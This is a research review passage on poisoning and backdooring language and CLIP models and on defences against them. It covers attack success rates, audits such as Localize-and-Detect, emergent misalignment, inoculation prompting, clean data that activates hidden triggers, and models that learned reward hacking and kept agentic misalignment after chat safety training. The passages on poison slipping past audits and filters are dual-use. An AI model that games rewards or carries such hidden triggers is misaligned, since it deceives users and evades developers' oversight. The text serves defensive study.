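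The team added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and repeated this for 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 models. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean spillover | Mean change on standard tests (points, either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% | 0.8 |
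| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% | 2.0 |

Spillover averaged 0.47% across all the models, but it exceeded 1% on two of them and reached 6.6% in the worst single case. Low spillover is good for users who never ask for a poem, but it makes the poison harder to detect, because a benchmark of other tasks will almost never show the planted item. The poison of Wan and colleagues spread to unseen tasks but needed a trigger phrase, whereas this kind needs no phrase but mostly stays in one task, so a test built to catch one could easily miss the other.

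Spillover also counts only the planted item. If the poisoned data had made the model ruder or less careful on other tasks, the detector wouldn't register the change, and the standard tests might not either.

Developers usually compute the training loss only on the answer. Sun and colleagues found that computing it on the instruction as well substantially reduced attack success.

A developer can also check the model after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original on 141 candidate tasks, picks the three where their predictions differ most, and looks for new text that keeps recurring in the answers. The audit raises an alarm if the same new text appears in at least 60% of answers to a task. It assumes the poisoned task is among the candidates, and it will tend to miss weaker attacks. The average success rate in *PoisonForge*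 was 38.8%, well below that threshold.

### Zero-shot accuracy in defences for CLIP

Encoders such as TeCoA learn to resist altered test pictures. Other CLIP defences deal with an attacker who alters the training pairs. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) put a small patch on some training pictures and gave them captions about bananas. A model trained on 3 million pairs, 75 of them altered this way, labelled 95% of patched test pictures "banana".

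Their defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on 100,000 clean pairs with two losses:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

$L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual loss, which pulls each picture towards its caption. $L_{\text{SS}}$ handles pictures and captions separately, pulling each picture towards a distorted copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy. A patched picture of a dog should then end up near other pictures of dogs again instead of near the word "banana".

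The table shows results for the patch attack with 1,500 poisoned pairs. Accuracy means zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and it is low throughout because the models were trained on only 3 million pairs.

| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Zero-shot accuracy | Patched pictures labelled "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 99.9% |
| Usual loss only | 18.5% | 99.8% |
| Self-matching loss only | 13.1% | 0.9% |
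| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% | 10.5% |

The third row shows why these papers report zero-shot accuracy. A defence that breaks the link between the patch and "banana" can also weaken CLIP's other links between pictures and text, and zero-shot accuracy measures how well those links survive. It doesn't show whether the backdoor still works. The second and fourth rows differ by 0.4 points in accuracy but by 89 points in attack success.

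The attack success rate also misses some errors. If the model labels a patched picture of a dog as a teapot, the defence counts as successful as long as "teapot" isn't the attacker's target label. Accuracy on patched pictures would reveal such errors, so a full report needs accuracy on clean pictures, accuracy on patched pictures and the attack success rate, each before and after the defence. ImageNet alone is also a narrow test of retained ability, while an average over many datasets can hide a collapse in accuracy on one of them.

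Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. Attack success fell to 0% and accuracy rose to 40.9%. The model had now trained on ImageNet's labels, so the 40.9% is a held-in score and gives little evidence of what the model can still do on other tasks, even though these results look like the best of any defence.

The results also depended on the source of the clean data. When the team took the clean pairs from COCO or SBU, two other caption collections, accuracy averaged about 15% over four kinds of attack, compared with 18.9% before the defence. The patch attack succeeded 29.3% of the time after fine-tuning on COCO and 2.5% after fine-tuning on SBU. On OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, which the team poisoned by fine-tuning, CleanCLIP cut attack success from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

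RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, both from one team, protect the model during pre-training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of captions. Every few passes over the data, it matches each picture to the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a deer with a caption about trucks will then usually be matched to a caption that isn't about trucks.

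Attacks on single chosen pictures succeeded 12.5% of the time with RoCLIP, down from 93.75%. Those percentages would fit a test on only 16 pictures. Zero-shot accuracy stayed close to ordinary CLIP's, but stronger attacks required more frequent matching, which lowered accuracy on some tasks. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), by the same three researchers, describes RoCLIP's loss of performance as a serious obstacle to using it.

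SafeCLIP, their replacement, first trains on pictures and captions separately, then makes one pass over the pairs at a very low learning rate. Pairs that still don't match well go into a "risky" set, and the model doesn't learn to connect those pictures with their captions unless the pairs later move into the safe set. Attack success fell to 0% without a loss of zero-shot accuracy. The two papers describe RoCLIP's loss of accuracy so differently partly because that loss depends on how much poison RoCLIP has to withstand, so an accuracy figure for a defence means little without the strength of the attack.

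### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Harmful behaviour can spread beyond the training task even if nobody plants a trigger. Fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws can lead it to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. New questions from the same field are the held-in test, and general questions, such as how to make money quickly, are the held-out test. The defences work in quite different ways:

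- A **KL penalty** adds a term to the loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the original model's, whatever the direction.
- **Persona vectors** add a pattern associated with "evil" answers to the model's internal numbers during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction themselves, and the developer removes the pattern afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting** does something similar in words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
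- **Interleaving** mixes in ordinary instructions with good answers, here 5% extra.

The team's own method, Interleaving++, chooses which ordinary examples to mix in. For each example $d$ it compares the average loss of several misaligned models with the loss of an aligned one:

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops examples with a tiny loss from dominating. Suppose it is negligible, the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5. The score is then 0.5, and the example ranks above one with losses of 2.0 and 2.2, which scores 0.1. High scores mark good answers that a misaligned model finds unlikely. The method also drops refusals, which made the trained models less coherent. None of the misaligned models had trained on the field under test, so the choice of examples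 was itself held out.

The table averages the results over the four fields.

| Defence | General questions, misaligned answers | General questions, incoherent answers | Same field, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
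| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success because they assume the customer wants the model to learn the narrow behaviour, and they require only that it stays narrow. A developer who suspects that the data is poisoned would want low figures in that column too, and would rank the methods differently.

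The middle column is needed because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned in this test, so a defence that produced nonsense would look safe. The code results show much less about the defences because there was little misalignment to reduce. After training on insecure code, the undefended model gave misaligned answers to only 4.0% of general questions, compared with 20% to 26% for the other fields.

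To measure the defences' side effects, the team fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks. The first is algebra with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean division. The second is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third is school mathematics, for which the team trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it tried good answers.

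| Defence | Swapped algebra | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| None | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona vectors | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving++ | 35.7% | 40.3% | Not reported |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all, presumably because the task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability. Persona vectors did no harm on the first two tasks but ruined the third, which used reinforcement learning. There the model has to learn from its own attempts, and the added pattern may have spoiled them. Testing on any one of these tasks alone would have missed at least one of the two failures.

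### Inoculation prompting and the cues it leaves behind

Inoculation did poorly on that 7-billion-parameter model, but Kaczér and colleagues found it effective on a 32-billion-parameter one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had good results with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest example, the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, then without that prompt the finished model often writes in capitals but answers in English. The prompt already leads the model to answer in Spanish during training, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general habits.

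The same idea worked on emergent misalignment. A prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant nearly eliminated broad misbehaviour after training on any of three narrow datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not have this effect, so the prompt's meaning matters, not just its presence.

Tan and colleagues also tried it against a backdoor, using training data with 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code that didn't. Telling the model in the prompt that it turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" greatly weakened the backdoor, even without naming the token. The defender still had to suspect a backdoor and know roughly what it did, since prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

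They noticed that some prompts could still bring out the broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three remedies, one of which was to mix bad data with good. GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, a format that resembled the insecure code, even though the questions were the same and had nothing to do with programming.

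Another remedy, training on good data afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python template fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

The third was inoculation, which in one case made the behaviour worse under some prompts. The training data contained 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for a name in that format, models without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Most inoculated models almost never did so without the inoculation prompt, but when the researchers restored it, nearly all the answers were "Hitler". Some models also answered "Hitler" when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt but shares several words with it.

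In other experiments, two changes made the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misaligned answers. With the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including the written reasoning behind each answer lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%.

Given these results, the low averages for interleaving could partly hide a cue that works in only one format, because Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats and averaged the scores.

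### When clean data makes the poison work

Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad data could cause harm on its own and that clean data confined this harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the bad data had almost no effect until they added clean data.

A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. Adding 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users made the trained model answer Michael in German 72% of the time, and everyone else in English. Training longer on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

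Their explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training can attach the hidden trait to either. It attaches it mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with the trigger is

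$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) \approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives $1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) \approx 76\%$. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the shape of the result matters more than its closeness to 72%.

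The effect also appeared when the bad examples showed a model cheating on small tasks to satisfy a grader, under an inoculation prompt that told it to cheat. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the team replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%.

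The choice of clean data mattered here too. When general instructions replaced the honest answers, the rate was 9.7%, and with school mathematics problems it was 6.0%. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's success.

The regression model doesn't explain why large amounts of poison sometimes work without any clean data, as they did on a small Gemma model. The language models were small, and nobody has shown the effect in full-scale training. Even so, a filter or audit that examines a suspicious dataset by itself can find it harmless even though it would create a backdoor in the final mixture. A fair test requires training a model on that mixture and then testing it with the features that set the suspicious examples apart, such as a name, a template or a system prompt.

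### Safety training on chat, tested on agents

The clearest case from a realistic training process is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described by Dubiński and colleagues. Models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, earning rewards without doing the tasks properly, and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

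Chat was the held-in task for that safety training, and agent work was held out. The harm had spread to both, but the training repaired the model's behaviour only in chat. A developer who tested the repaired model only in conversation would have found nothing wrong.

Inoculation prompting did better in the same study, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Training in the study used the model's own answers and included its reasoning, both of which also helped in the smaller experiments. But the Anthropic team tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how they would behave if they were given a similar prompt in use.
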